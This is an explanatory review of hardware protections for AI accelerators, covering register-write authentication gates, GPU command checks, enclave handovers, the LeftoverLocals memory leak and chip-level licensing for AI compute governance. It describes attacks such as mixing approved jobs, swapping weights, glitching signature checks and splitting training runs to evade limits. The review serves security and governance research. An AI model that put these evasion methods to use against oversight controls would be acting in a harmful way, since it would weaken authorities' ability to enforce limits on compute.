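Some designs authenticate each register write as it arrives and pass it on immediately. This can fail if software combines writes from two approved jobs. For example, job A might have N = 512 and a 2,048-byte result buffer, while job B has N = 1,024 and a larger buffer. Software sends the first six writes of job A, which contain the addresses, and then the last six of job B, which contain the sizes, the control settings and the start bit. The accelerator then writes 4,096 bytes into job A's 2,048-byte buffer, even though the authority approved each write.

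El-Hadedy tried this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs. A list of 12 writes can be split at any of 11 places, which gives 11,000 attempts. With a tag on each write, the model accelerator accepted everything, and in 8,000 attempts it started with a configuration that no authority had approved.

The other 3,000 attempts came from the last three split points. The first nine writes contain the addresses and sizes, while the last three contain the control settings and start bit, which are the same in every job. Splitting after the ninth, tenth or eleventh write therefore reproduces job A exactly. The 8,000 follows from the job format, which has eight harmful split points for each of 1,000 pairs, so it doesn't measure an attacker's success rate.

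Numbering the writes doesn't help if the numbers only have to increase. Suppose job A's writes are numbered 1 to 12 and job B's are numbered 13 to 24. Software can deliver 1 to 6 and then 19 to 24, and the numbers still increase. A stricter counter, which must increase by exactly one, rejects number 19 and prevents the job from starting, but by then job A's first six values are already in the registers. When the model checked whole jobs instead of individual writes, it released no writes in any attempt.

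This comparison understates how well a strict counter works. Each matrix job rewrites all 12 registers, so the next complete job would normally replace any leftover values before they did harm. They would matter on a device where some jobs rely on settings they don't write themselves. A strict counter also makes every later write wait if one goes missing, whereas WADJET can skip a missing job. The case for checking whole jobs is therefore strongest against designs with a loose counter or none.

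### The tests, the proof and the cost

El-Hadedy ran the 30-layer test model 100 times on hardware, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. He then tested six kinds of change, altering the tag, one of the three addresses, the sizes or the control settings. He tried each kind ten times at each of the model's 210 job positions, for a total of 12,600 altered jobs, and added 2,100 exact repeats. The gate rejected all 14,700 and released a fresh approved job after each rejection.

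These tests mainly show that the circuit around the cipher works. They provide little evidence of the cipher's strength, since any working tag check would reject random alterations almost every time. The verdicts also came from the gate's own status register, because the processor can't read the accelerator's registers. As a partial outside check, El-Hadedy compared the accelerator's output with a software reference for 1,980 approved jobs, and all matched.

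The campaign didn't include reordered jobs, bus errors or writes that arrive while the gate is busy. For these, El-Hadedy relied on a mathematical proof about the gate's Verilog, the source code from which tools generate the circuit. A solver proved 33 properties by induction, showing that they hold at the start and that each clock cycle preserves them. One property is that the gate can write to the accelerator only after the cipher has reported a valid tag and the sequence check has passed. Another is that the gate has stored the job's number by the time release begins.

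The proof allows any sequence of inputs and any output from the cipher. To check that the properties could detect a mistake, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the Verilog, such as a missing sequence comparison, and the proof failed each time. The proof doesn't show that the cipher computes correctly, which he checked with NIST's test values, or that the tools turned the Verilog into the right circuit. It also assumes a single reset at the start.

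Starting a sealed job takes about 13 microseconds, compared with about 3 for writing the registers directly. Most of the extra time goes on 51 writes by the processor, 50 to load the sealed job into the gate and one to start the gate. The extra time doesn't depend on the size of the matrices. It adds up to about 2.1 milliseconds over the model's 210 jobs, and El-Hadedy puts it at 0.5% to 1.4% of a job's running time. But he didn't measure how long the authority takes to seal a job and send it over the network, which could well be more than ten microseconds. The authority could hide some of this delay by sealing jobs in advance, but that would leave more unused approvals with untrusted software.

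The gate uses 3,965 lookup tables, about 7% of a small FPGA and roughly three-quarters as many as the accelerator itself.

### What the gate takes on trust

The biggest weakness is that software on the processor can reset the FPGA's programmable logic or load a different configuration on the test system's chip, a Zynq-7020. A hostile operating system could clear the gate's key, load its own and approve any job, or it could remove the gate altogether. El-Hadedy states that a product must keep these controls in TrustZone's secure world, which the prototype doesn't do. In the prototype, an ordinary provisioning program loads the key, and the design simply trusts that program.

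He criticises software monitors in TrustZone partly because TrustZone has known weaknesses where it connects to programmable logic. His own design also needs TrustZone, but the secure world would only have to protect one key and a few controls instead of inspecting every job.

The gate also doesn't wait for the accelerator to finish before it accepts another job. In the tests, the software waited for the completion interrupt, but hostile software wouldn't have to. Whether new register values could disturb a running job depends on the accelerator. El-Hadedy leaves it to future work to make the gate wait for the idle signal.

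WADJET is a preprint by one author, El-Hadedy, who tested the design on a small embedded device. The hardware design files are unpublished because they belong to a sponsored project, so outsiders can't rerun the proof on the actual Verilog. The argument for holding back a whole job is easy to check on paper, but the claim that this gate does so correctly depends on El-Hadedy's own evidence.

The design suits accelerators whose entire job is a list of register writes. GPU drivers instead put groups of commands in memory and then write the commands' address to a register. A gate in front of that register would authenticate the address, but software could still change the commands stored there. To check GPU commands, a designer needs to check them where they arrive or protect the command memory separately.

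### Checks inside the accelerator

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) puts the check in the GPU's command processor, which fetches commands and passes them to the computing engines. When an application opens a secure channel, the command processor creates a key for the channel, encrypts the key so that only the application can read it, and signs a statement that proves the key came from a genuine GPU. It then decrypts and authenticates every group of commands on the channel. A counter for each channel lets it detect dropped, repeated or reordered commands.

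Graviton also protects the memory that the commands refer to. The driver can propose where to place data, but the command processor updates the page tables and will not map one application's protected pages into another's address space. The application can request a fingerprint of code already in GPU memory to confirm that nobody changed it on the way there.

Volos and colleagues had no GPU with a programmable command processor, so they emulated the changes in software on an NVIDIA card. They report slowdowns of 17% to 33%. The 17% figure is for training a small image-recognition network, and it assumes a hardware decryption engine that they didn't have. Without that engine, training the same network slowed by 53%, because it launches many short programs and software takes 3 microseconds to decrypt each launch. They estimate that hardware would take about 30 nanoseconds.

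Whoever holds a channel's key can issue any command on that channel. In Graviton, the application holds the key, protected by an enclave on the processor. The GPU can establish that the application sent a command, but no other party has to approve it, so a compromised application can properly authenticate a job that its owner never wanted. El-Hadedy's authority builds the list of writes itself, from buffer addresses fixed at setup and matrix sizes that it holds, so software on the processor cannot influence what the authority seals.

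*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) goes further than Graviton by letting the accelerator take instructions from a completely untrusted processor, but it gives up the ability to block unapproved jobs. The instructions can never output private data unencrypted, whatever order they arrive in, so a user who cares only about secrecy doesn't need anyone to approve the jobs.

For users who also want to verify the result, GuardNN computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the inputs, weights, output and full instruction sequence. The accelerator signs the hashes at the end, and the user checks them against what should have run. Signing took 4.8 milliseconds. The FPGA prototype kept data secret but did not detect tampering. Hua and colleagues used simulation to test a version that does both, and it slowed one image-recognition network by about 5%.

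A customer can discard an answer that fails this check, so checking afterwards is often good enough. Checking afterwards is much less useful to an authority that wants to stop a forbidden training run, because the run has happened by the time anybody sees the hashes. An operator that wants to hide a job could also decline to request the signature.

### Checks in a software monitor

A trusted monitor on the main processor can hold back a whole task without changes to the accelerator. CAGE, the system in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, does this in Arm's most privileged firmware. The ordinary driver prepares a dummy task with the right structure but no sensitive data. The user separately supplies signatures for the program code, the descriptions of the data buffers and the expected order of tasks.

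When the dummy task is ready, the monitor locks the accelerator's registers and the memory that holds the code. It builds the real buffers in protected memory, verifies the signatures, and checks that no other task is hidden in the accelerator. Then it writes the start command itself. Unlike WADJET, this also protects the program and the data. The monitor needs 1,301 extra lines of code for GPUs and another 140 for FPGAs. In tests, programs ran 0.58% to 5.31% slower on GPUs and 9.61% to 16.30% slower on FPGAs.

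CAGE is weaker against replay. Its signatures cover the order of tasks, but the paper only suggests adding version numbers to stop someone from reusing an old set of signed tasks.

StrongBox, an earlier design for GPUs on Arm devices, has a similar monitor in TrustZone. According to El-Hadedy, the monitor checks the registers that the untrusted driver wrote and detects changes to the order of tasks, but the StrongBox paper describes no protection against a repeated task. StrongBox's reported slowdown is 4.70% to 15.26%. Its monitor relies on software in TrustZone's secure world, which Arm's newer architecture treats as untrusted.

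A monitor is easier to update than a circuit and can inspect things a simple gate can't interpret, such as page tables. But it runs on every task, and one exploitable bug in it defeats the check. It is still the more practical choice for a phone or server with no room for extra hardware.

### Checks on each message

*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) protects accelerators on rented FPGAs from the cloud operator, even one with physical access. A module called the Shield surrounds the accelerator. It decrypts and authenticates each register write, then stores the value in the accelerator's register, so a job can arrive in pieces. The paper describes counters that protect memory against replay, but none for register messages. If the Shield works as published, software could mix parts of approved jobs in the way El-Hadedy modelled.

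Salus, which links an enclave on the processor to an FPGA, numbers its register messages within each session. El-Hadedy notes that the Salus paper doesn't say whether the numbers must be consecutive, so it isn't clear whether mixing would succeed. He modelled the published rules and didn't run either system.

The Shield protects data much better than WADJET does. It attaches an authentication tag to each chunk of memory, which reveals whether someone has changed the chunk or moved it to another address. An old copy of a chunk put back at its original address would still have a valid tag, so the Shield can also keep a counter on the chip for each chunk that changes and include the counter in the tag. With the Shield's protection, a convolution layer took 1.20 to 1.35 times as long as without it, and a digit-recognition program took 1.85 to 3.15 times as long.

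| Design | Where the check runs | What it accepts or rejects | Repeated work | Data in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADJET | Gate in FPGA logic | A whole job | Rejected | Unprotected |
| Graviton | GPU command processor | A group of commands | Rejected | Protected |
| CAGE | Monitor in Arm firmware | A task and its program | Version numbers suggested, not built | Protected |
| StrongBox | Monitor in TrustZone | A GPU task | No protection described | Protected |
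| ShEF | Shield in FPGA logic | One register message | No counter described for register messages | Protected |
| Salus | FPGA logic, with an enclave on the processor | One register message | Rejected | Left to the accelerator's developer |
| GuardNN | The accelerator | Nothing in advance; the user checks signed hashes | Visible in the signed hashes | Protected |

El-Hadedy names ShEF and CAGE as schemes that could protect the data behind his gate, but he didn't test either combination.

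### What an approval covers

An approval can cover a job's commands, its program, its weights or its inputs. WADJET covers only the commands. Its accelerator has a fixed function, so there is no separate program to approve, but software can still replace the weights.

Suppose an authority has approved one run of the test model, which consists of 210 sealed matrix multiplications. The operator has a second version of the model, fine-tuned for a purpose the authority has refused. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in the weight matrices but usually doesn't change their dimensions, so the second version needs the same 210 multiplications. The operator puts the new weights in the buffer and submits the sealed jobs. Each tag is valid and each sequence number is new, so the gate releases all 210 jobs, and the accelerator runs the unapproved version.

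The operator doesn't need to break in to do this, because filling the buffers is part of the untrusted software's normal work. The operator can also run models of a different shape. A smaller weight matrix fits into a larger one if zeros fill the remaining space. A larger one can be cut into blocks. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix takes four approved 512 by 512 multiplications, and the processor adds up the partial results. An approved list of multiplications therefore limits how much arithmetic the accelerator does, but does little to restrict what the arithmetic is for. That may be enough for an authority that wants to ration computing power, as some chip-level licences aim to do, but it isn't enough to enforce a list of permitted models.

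The obvious remedy is to include a hash of the weights in the approval. The hardware then has to hash the buffer before the job starts and stop software from changing it until the accelerator has read it. GuardNN hashes the weights once, when they enter protected memory, and checks every later read for tampering. For one large image-recognition network, loading the weights took 43.3 milliseconds per session. A gate that checked such a hash could refuse any job whose weights weren't on the authority's list, but none of these designs includes one.

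Approval is harder to check when the weights change during the job. In one of El-Hadedy's tests, a trainer used the accelerator's results to update the model as it ran. After each update, the weights would no longer match the approved hash, so the authority would have to approve the new weights, or approve the training procedure and trust the hardware to follow it.

Programmable accelerators have the same problem with code. A GPU command gives the address of a program, and replacing the program at that address changes the job without changing the command. CAGE covers this case with the user's signature, and Graviton lets the application measure the code in place. But a signature on a general matrix-multiplication program doesn't restrict which model runs, because nearly every neural network can use the same program.

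Inputs are the least practical part of a job to approve in advance. The authority could hash a user's first prompt, with some loss of privacy, but each later layer's input is the previous layer's output, which nobody knows until the model runs. Approving those inputs would mean stopping after every layer or doing the computation twice. Signed hashes provided after the run, as in GuardNN, are a more realistic way to check which inputs were used.

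## Passing the accelerator from one job to the next

When an accelerator finishes a job, its registers still hold that job's addresses, its internal memory may hold some of the data, and a few of its writes may not have reached main memory. The next program to use the accelerator could read these leftovers or be harmed by them. A safe handover therefore requires several steps in the correct order.

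Suppose the security monitor on the example chip takes the accelerator from enclave 1 and gives it to enclave 2. It needs to do the following:

1. Stop new commands by withdrawing enclave 1's access to the control registers.
2. Wait for the running job to finish, or cancel it by resetting the device.
3. Close the DMA port to enclave 1's memory.
4. Clear the control registers, any pending interrupt and the accelerator's internal memory.
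5. Give identifier 2 access to the registers, send the device's interrupts to enclave 2 and open the DMA port to its memory.
6. Admit enclave 2's first job.

If the monitor checks that the device is idle before it closes the registers, enclave 1 can start another job between the two steps.

If the monitor doesn't wait for the accelerator to finish one job before passing it to the next, one enclave can write to another's memory. Enclave 1 could set its output address to 0x91000000, which belongs to enclave 2, and start a large multiplication. The DMA port would normally block the result, but the accelerator spends some time reading inputs and weights before it writes anything. If the monitor opens the port to enclave 2's memory during that time, the port allows the write and the result overwrites enclave 2's data.

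An idle signal may not be enough either, because writes the accelerator has already sent can still be queued on the bus, as in PCI Express's Delayed Posted Redirection flaw. If the monitor waits for the accelerator to go idle, a job that never ends can also hold the accelerator forever, so the monitor needs a time limit after which it resets the accelerator and discards the result.

If the DMA port closes too early, a legitimate job can lose part of its result. CURE's filter diverts blocked writes to unused memory, so the accelerator might still set its done bit. If the port stays open too long, enclave 2 can supply one of enclave 1's addresses and fetch enclave 1's weights. On a machine with an IOMMU, the monitor must also wait until the IOMMU drops its cached translations.

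Leftover register values do harm when the next job doesn't write every register. A reset usually clears them, but it can also erase something the system needs, such as the sequence number in WADJET's gate.

An interrupt can reach the wrong enclave during the handover. If the monitor redirects interrupts too late, enclave 1 receives the signal that enclave 2's job has finished, and enclave 2 may wait indefinitely. If an interrupt from enclave 1's job is still pending when the monitor redirects them, enclave 2 receives it, treats its own job as finished and reads a half-written result. A well-written driver therefore also checks the done bit.

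### Switching a phone's accelerator for each job

Phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator that ordinary apps use for tasks such as photo editing. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model in TrustZone's secure world take turns with those apps on one NPU.

A small trusted driver carries out the switch. It blocks the ordinary operating system from the NPU's registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world. It then waits for any ordinary job to finish before letting the NPU access secure memory. If it granted access before the wait, a job still running from a compromised operating system could copy the model's weights into ordinary memory. Because the interrupts are redirected before the wait, the signal from the last ordinary job can arrive in the secure world, and the trusted driver must not treat it as the end of a secure job.

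The operating system still schedules jobs on the NPU. For each secure job, the trusted driver places an empty "shadow job" in the operating system's queue. When the shadow job reaches the front, the operating system hands the NPU to the trusted driver, which checks that the real job is ready, that it has not run before and that its sequence number is the next one. A hostile operating system can therefore delay secure jobs but can't repeat or reorder them.

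This division keeps most of the driver out of the secure world. The full NPU driver and the parts of Linux it needs come to more than 60,000 lines of code, while the trusted driver has about 1,000. The division also saves time, because detaching the NPU from one full driver and attaching it to another took 32 milliseconds, mostly for power, frequency and other device management. At that rate, a switch before each of the 210 multiplications in El-Hadedy's test model would add 6.7 seconds to every run.

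Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on a small development board. Switching took 1.6% to 2.7% of the time before the first token (the first piece of the reply) and 2.3% to 5.7% of the time spent generating the rest. They also ran language models alongside image-recognition programs. Compared with sharing the NPU entirely within the ordinary world, the image programs slowed by up to another 3.8% and the language models by up to another 3.0%.

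The secure world clears main memory before returning it, but the paper doesn't describe clearing the NPU's internal buffers when the NPU goes back to ordinary apps. If a later job can read those buffers, some of the model's weights or intermediate results could leak.

Handing over main memory can take much longer than handing over the NPU. TrustZone protects only a few continuous regions, and *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that assembling 8 GB of continuous memory on a board with 16 GB took 6.44 seconds, against 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Reserving the memory permanently avoided this delay but cut a database's throughput from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Releasing it after every request made the first token take about two and a half times as long.

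FlexServe protects individual pages instead. Its monitor runs beneath the operating system and removes the protected pages from the address tables of the operating system and the DMA devices. The operating system can still request the pages back, but can't read them while they are protected. On average, FlexServe produced the first token 2.44 times as fast as an optimised TrustZone system that also used the NPU, and ordinary applications kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

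Wang and colleagues rejected page-level protection because the extra address translation slowed ordinary applications by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. FlexServe avoids this slowdown when no secure job is active by turning the translation off, but Wang and colleagues point out that the system must first clear all the memory that the translation protected. A phone that turns protection off between requests therefore can't keep a model cached in that memory.

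### When an owner or device disappears

Some handovers are unplanned, because an enclave can crash in the middle of a job or an operating system that manages the devices can reset or replace a GPU. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for the security monitor to handle these cases.

A composite enclave joins a program on the processor to one or more devices. The program and the device exchange data through a region of memory that only they can access, which the monitor sets up with a connect operation. If either side dies, the monitor immediately makes the other the region's only owner. This asynchronous disconnect prevents anything else from accessing data left in the region.

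The operating system must later request a synchronous disconnect, which notifies the survivor and frees the region. The monitor refuses any new connection until this has happened. Without that rule, the operating system could replace a genuine GPU with a malicious one while the enclave kept sending weights. The customer must also verify the new device before the enclave sends it data.

If the enclave that controls the device dies, the monitor fills the shared region with zeros, and the device has to reset. Schneider and colleagues also consider an application that reaches the device through a separate driver enclave. If the application dies, the driver enclave can tell the device to erase that application's data.

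The first of two case studies ran a modified version of Keystone, an open-source TEE, on a RISC-V processor on an FPGA, with small Arduino boards imitating keyboards and sensors. The second adapted a GPU-style accelerator with 4,096 cores in clusters of eight, adding a memory-protection unit with four entries to each cluster. Between tasks, 216 lines of firmware clear the cluster's scratchpad, a fast internal memory that programs manage themselves, and load new memory permissions.

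The changes raised the time for a context switch from about 4,730 to 4,950 processor cycles, regardless of the size of the shared region. The processor spends these 220 extra cycles when the monitor changes memory permissions on entering or leaving an enclave. They don't include waiting for DMA or clearing the accelerator's scratchpad, and Schneider and colleagues give no separate time for the accelerator's handover.

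The protection units also lowered the accelerator's clock speed in the circuit design from 750 to 666 MHz. The paper reports this as a 15% reduction, but the two speeds give 11%. The prototype does not support interrupts, so the processor repeatedly checks whether a device has finished, and the proposed routing of interrupts to the right enclave remains untested. Keystone's 16 protection entries limit the system to seven enclaves if each has one shared region.

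### What uncleared GPU memory exposed

In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear local memory, the GPU's version of a scratchpad, when a program ended. Another user's program could then reserve the same memory and copy out the data left there. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs and fewer than ten lines of GPU code.

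They demonstrated the attack on a chatbot running a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. Each read yielded about 5.5 MB, adding up to 181 MB over one query. The attacker first compared the stolen weights with public models to identify the one in use. The input to the model's last layer was 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker could steal that input and multiply it by the public weights to reconstruct the chatbot's reply, with a few missing or incorrect words.

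The demonstration depended on an open model. The researchers also replaced one of the chatbot's multiplication routines with a more conventional one that kept the whole input in local memory, though they say a more complex attack would have worked without that change. The leak itself required neither the open model nor the replacement routine.

| Manufacturer | Products on which the leak appeared | Position on 1 February 2024 |
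|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, third-generation iPad Air, M2 MacBook Air | iPad patched; A17 and M3 chips fixed; M2 MacBook Air apparently still affected |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Still affected |
| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs, according to Google | Fix released in December 2023 |

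NVIDIA and Arm said that their devices were not affected, and the researchers found no leak on the two Intel GPUs they tested.

One driver for AMD's GPUs already cleared local memory after each program, but it used a separate program in the same queue to do this. An attacker's program could run between the two and read the data before it was cleared. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that running a program and clearing its memory must be one indivisible operation.

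AMD's eventual remedy was a new operating mode that, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* describes a Linux version that makes programs take turns and uses a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that erases leftover data.

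Further flaws affected other kinds of GPU storage. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a flaw involving leftover values in registers. The protective mode against it is off unless an administrator enables it, and AMD expects a larger slowdown where more processes would otherwise have run in parallel. AMD began releasing the fixes in May 2024, but the fix listed for separate virtual machines on the MI210, a data-centre GPU, includes firmware dated June 2025. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a flaw that could let one process read another's leftover data in the GPU's much larger global memory. Linux drivers have a fix from kernel version 6.10.

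### Several jobs inside one NPU

Clearing memory between jobs doesn't help when two jobs run at once. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one extra bit to mark each core and scratchpad entry in an NPU as secure or normal.

In a core's private scratchpad, a job can't read an entry whose mark differs from the core's current mark. It can overwrite the entry, but doing so changes the entry's mark. A normal job therefore can't read old secure data, so no one has to erase it. If a normal job overwrites an entry that a paused secure job still needs, the secure job's next read fails instead of returning the altered value. In a scratchpad that several cores share, normal cores can't read or write secure entries until a special instruction releases those entries.

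NPU cores also send intermediate results to one another over a network on the chip. Each message starts with the sender's mark, and the receiving core rejects the message if that mark doesn't match its own. But a hostile driver could still assign a job to the wrong secure cores. For example, a job written for four cores in a square might get four in a row and send some of its results to cores it wasn't using. A trusted program called the NPU Monitor therefore checks the layout, along with the job's code, before loading the job.

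sNPU also checks each DMA request once inside the NPU, before the request splits into packets of perhaps 64 bytes. An IOMMU has to check every packet. On an FPGA prototype, Feng and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from these protections, compared with up to 20% for existing access checks, and they estimate the extra hardware at less than 1%.

Like TrustZone's single bit, the mark doesn't distinguish between two customers' secure jobs, so the NPU Monitor has to give them scratchpad areas that don't overlap. The design also doesn't cover side channels, such as learning about another customer's job from its effect on timing.

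### Partitions in data-centre GPUs

Cloud providers can split one large GPU between customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each partition its own computing units and part of the GPU's memory. Two customers can then run jobs at the same time without using the same local memory, which blocks the simplest form of LeftoverLocals.

Sorensen and Khlaaf expected NVIDIA's vGPU and AMD's MxGPU, which share a GPU between virtual machines, to give similar protection. They couldn't confirm this because the manufacturers publish too little about how these systems work. However, AMD's separate fix for virtual machines on the MI210 indicates that a boundary between virtual machines did not by itself prevent the register leak.

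When a provider reassigns a GPU partition to a new customer, that customer can inherit the previous customer's data unless the provider completes the same handover steps as for a whole GPU. Partitions on one card share its connection to the host, so one customer's traffic can affect another's timing. Partitioning alone doesn't protect customers from the host's software, which creates and assigns the partitions.

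### Exclusive use or sharing

Giving one job exclusive use of an accelerator is easier to secure but can waste much of its capacity. Feng and colleagues found that most of the workloads they examined used less than half of the computing capacity of a core in Google's TPU, a data-centre accelerator. Fixed partitions recover some of this capacity, but one partition can sit idle while a job in another needs more. Letting jobs take turns avoids fixed partitions, but saving, clearing and restoring an NPU's scratchpad at every small operation added more than 25% overhead in Feng and colleagues' tests. Switching less often reduces this overhead but makes the other jobs wait longer.

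For a data-centre model with a steady stream of requests, exclusive use is usually better. The operator can fill idle capacity by processing more of the same customer's requests together, and handovers are rare enough that setup and teardown times like CURE's hardly matter. On a phone, reserving the NPU for one occasional secure job would keep every other app from using it. Taking turns, as in TZ-LLM, adds only a few per cent overhead there, although a product would also need to clear the NPU's internal memory.

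Running jobs from different customers side by side offers the largest gain in utilisation, but there is less evidence that it can be done safely. sNPU's near-zero overhead was shown in a research prototype, while AMD's protective mode for GPUs already on sale stops processes from running in parallel.

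## Licences that restrict the chip's owner

Proposals to enforce AI rules in hardware treat the chip's owner as the adversary. An outside authority, such as a regulator or a group of governments, limits what the owner can run. The owner may gain by breaking the limit, and has years to open the chip, disconnect it from the network or send it to a laboratory.

Because the owner has the chip, they can block a stop signal from an authority. A reliable off-switch therefore has to make the chip stop by default and run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, like a dead man's switch on a train.

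### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie builds this switch into the accelerator's own circuits. His design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs for correct results, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. A block receives and spends its permission in six steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
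2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation of the controlled logic takes one unit from the allowance, and at zero the logic stops.

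The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each licence works for only one nonce, which prevents replay as long as nonces don't repeat. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie's area estimate is arithmetically correct. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he allows 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. The size of each block is less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls 40,000 transistors a tight budget once the block includes defences against power measurements and deliberate voltage faults, judging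 by the area such defences take up in smartcards. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, the total would rise to 5%.

The design uses many blocks to make physical attacks expensive. An owner who edits circuits with an ion beam has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and then repeat the work on every chip. But redundancy doesn't help against a design mistake, because all 10,000 copies would share it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use secret keys instead of public ones and some that use no cryptography. The owner might also find a route through the chip that no block controls, so somebody has to audit the layout.

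These licences permit use of the chip for any job. An adder works the same way in a weather simulation as in a forbidden training run, and the block beside it has no information about which one is running. The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a chip that is switched on but idle doesn't use it up. Petrie leaves licences for particular model weights or approved workloads to future work. They would require a substantial addition, because each block would need a trustworthy description of the whole job from elsewhere on the chip.

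### Offline licensing

Petrie had earlier proposed a similar switch in firmware, which manufacturers could introduce sooner. Researchers at RAND call this approach offline licensing, because the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the RAND version, in which a GPU whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. The mechanism resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence.

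Firmware licensing relies on secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual physical attack, in which the owner replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. This can make the chip accept a false signature. Some chips have defences, such as repeating the check, but the owner still has to defeat only one mechanism instead of thousands.

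Petrie and Aarne also suggest a way to connect these licences to jobs. Auditors would review signed records of what the owner's machines had run, and the authority would renew the licence only if the records were acceptable. The chip would enforce the expiry date, but people would judge the jobs, so a forbidden job could run until the current licence expired. Monthly licences, for example, might not interrupt a three-week training run.

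### A separate processor for the rules

Hardware can stop a forbidden job before it finishes only if it has information about the job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to provide that information, called flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All the chip's data and instructions would pass through or near this processor, which could sign statements about past jobs or block new ones. Its design would be open so that governments that distrust one another could all inspect it.

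The rules might require developers to hold a licence for any training run above a certain size, or require the authority to sign each run individually. Signing each run is job authorisation, as in WADJET, except that the job may occupy thousands of chips for months.

If inspectors only need to verify what the owner did, an enclosure that shows visible signs of tampering may be enough. If the chip has to obey a rule in future, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this, including capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though nobody has published a good estimate of the cost per device.

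### What the guarantee processor would have to observe

On its own, each accelerator in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. To recognise the run, the guarantee processors need to observe what each chip computes and how data moves between chips. Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of information:

| Source | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure, and snapshots of its weights |
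| Programs sent to the accelerator | The kind of computation, if the accelerator runs them faithfully |
| Network traffic | Which accelerators are working on the same job |
| Performance counters | The number of operations and the pattern of memory use |
| Power consumption | The rough type of workload, as a check on the other sources |

The position of the guarantee processor determines how far an authority can trust these observations. A device in a spare PCI Express slot could read the accelerator's memory, but a skilled owner might feed it false data. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", a component on the only path into the accelerator. On existing servers, a replacement network card could be a partial interlock, because traffic between servers has to pass through it.

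One way to check a particular run is to have the developer declare every operation. The guarantee processor would then recompute a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this processor powerful enough to recheck one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. Developers couldn't always declare the operations in advance, because in some models the input determines which parts are used. They would then have to declare each operation as it happened.

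The record of operations also grows quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 KB per second for each accelerator, so 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB every second, too much for every device to store. They assume only ten programs per second on each accelerator, and real workloads may run many more.

Measuring the size of a run is easier than identifying it. The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that went into the model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a log with an entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the log to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries and, where both logs list the same accelerator, keeps the higher number.

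Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends a result back. With a single running total, A would receive 3,000 from B, add its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators takes about 30 MB, small enough to send along with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

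A limit on FLOP can stop an oversized run without anyone revealing the model, but it doesn't show what the model is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a job that looks for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

### Splitting a large run into small ones

An owner can try to get around a limit on the size of a run by splitting the work into smaller runs. The simplest method is to save the model just below the limit, load its weights onto the chips as outside data and start a "new" run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor confirm where large amounts of outside data came from, or imposing a delay before the chips can use the data. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, an owner who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs, with nine delays between them totalling 27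 months.

The owner could also run the pieces at the same time and combine their results outside the system. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to slow this down. That seems optimistic, because some newer training methods exchange results far less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines that synchronised every 38 minutes. A delay of a few seconds would barely slow such a run. Limiting the amount of unexplained data looks more promising, since each exchange involves a lot of it.

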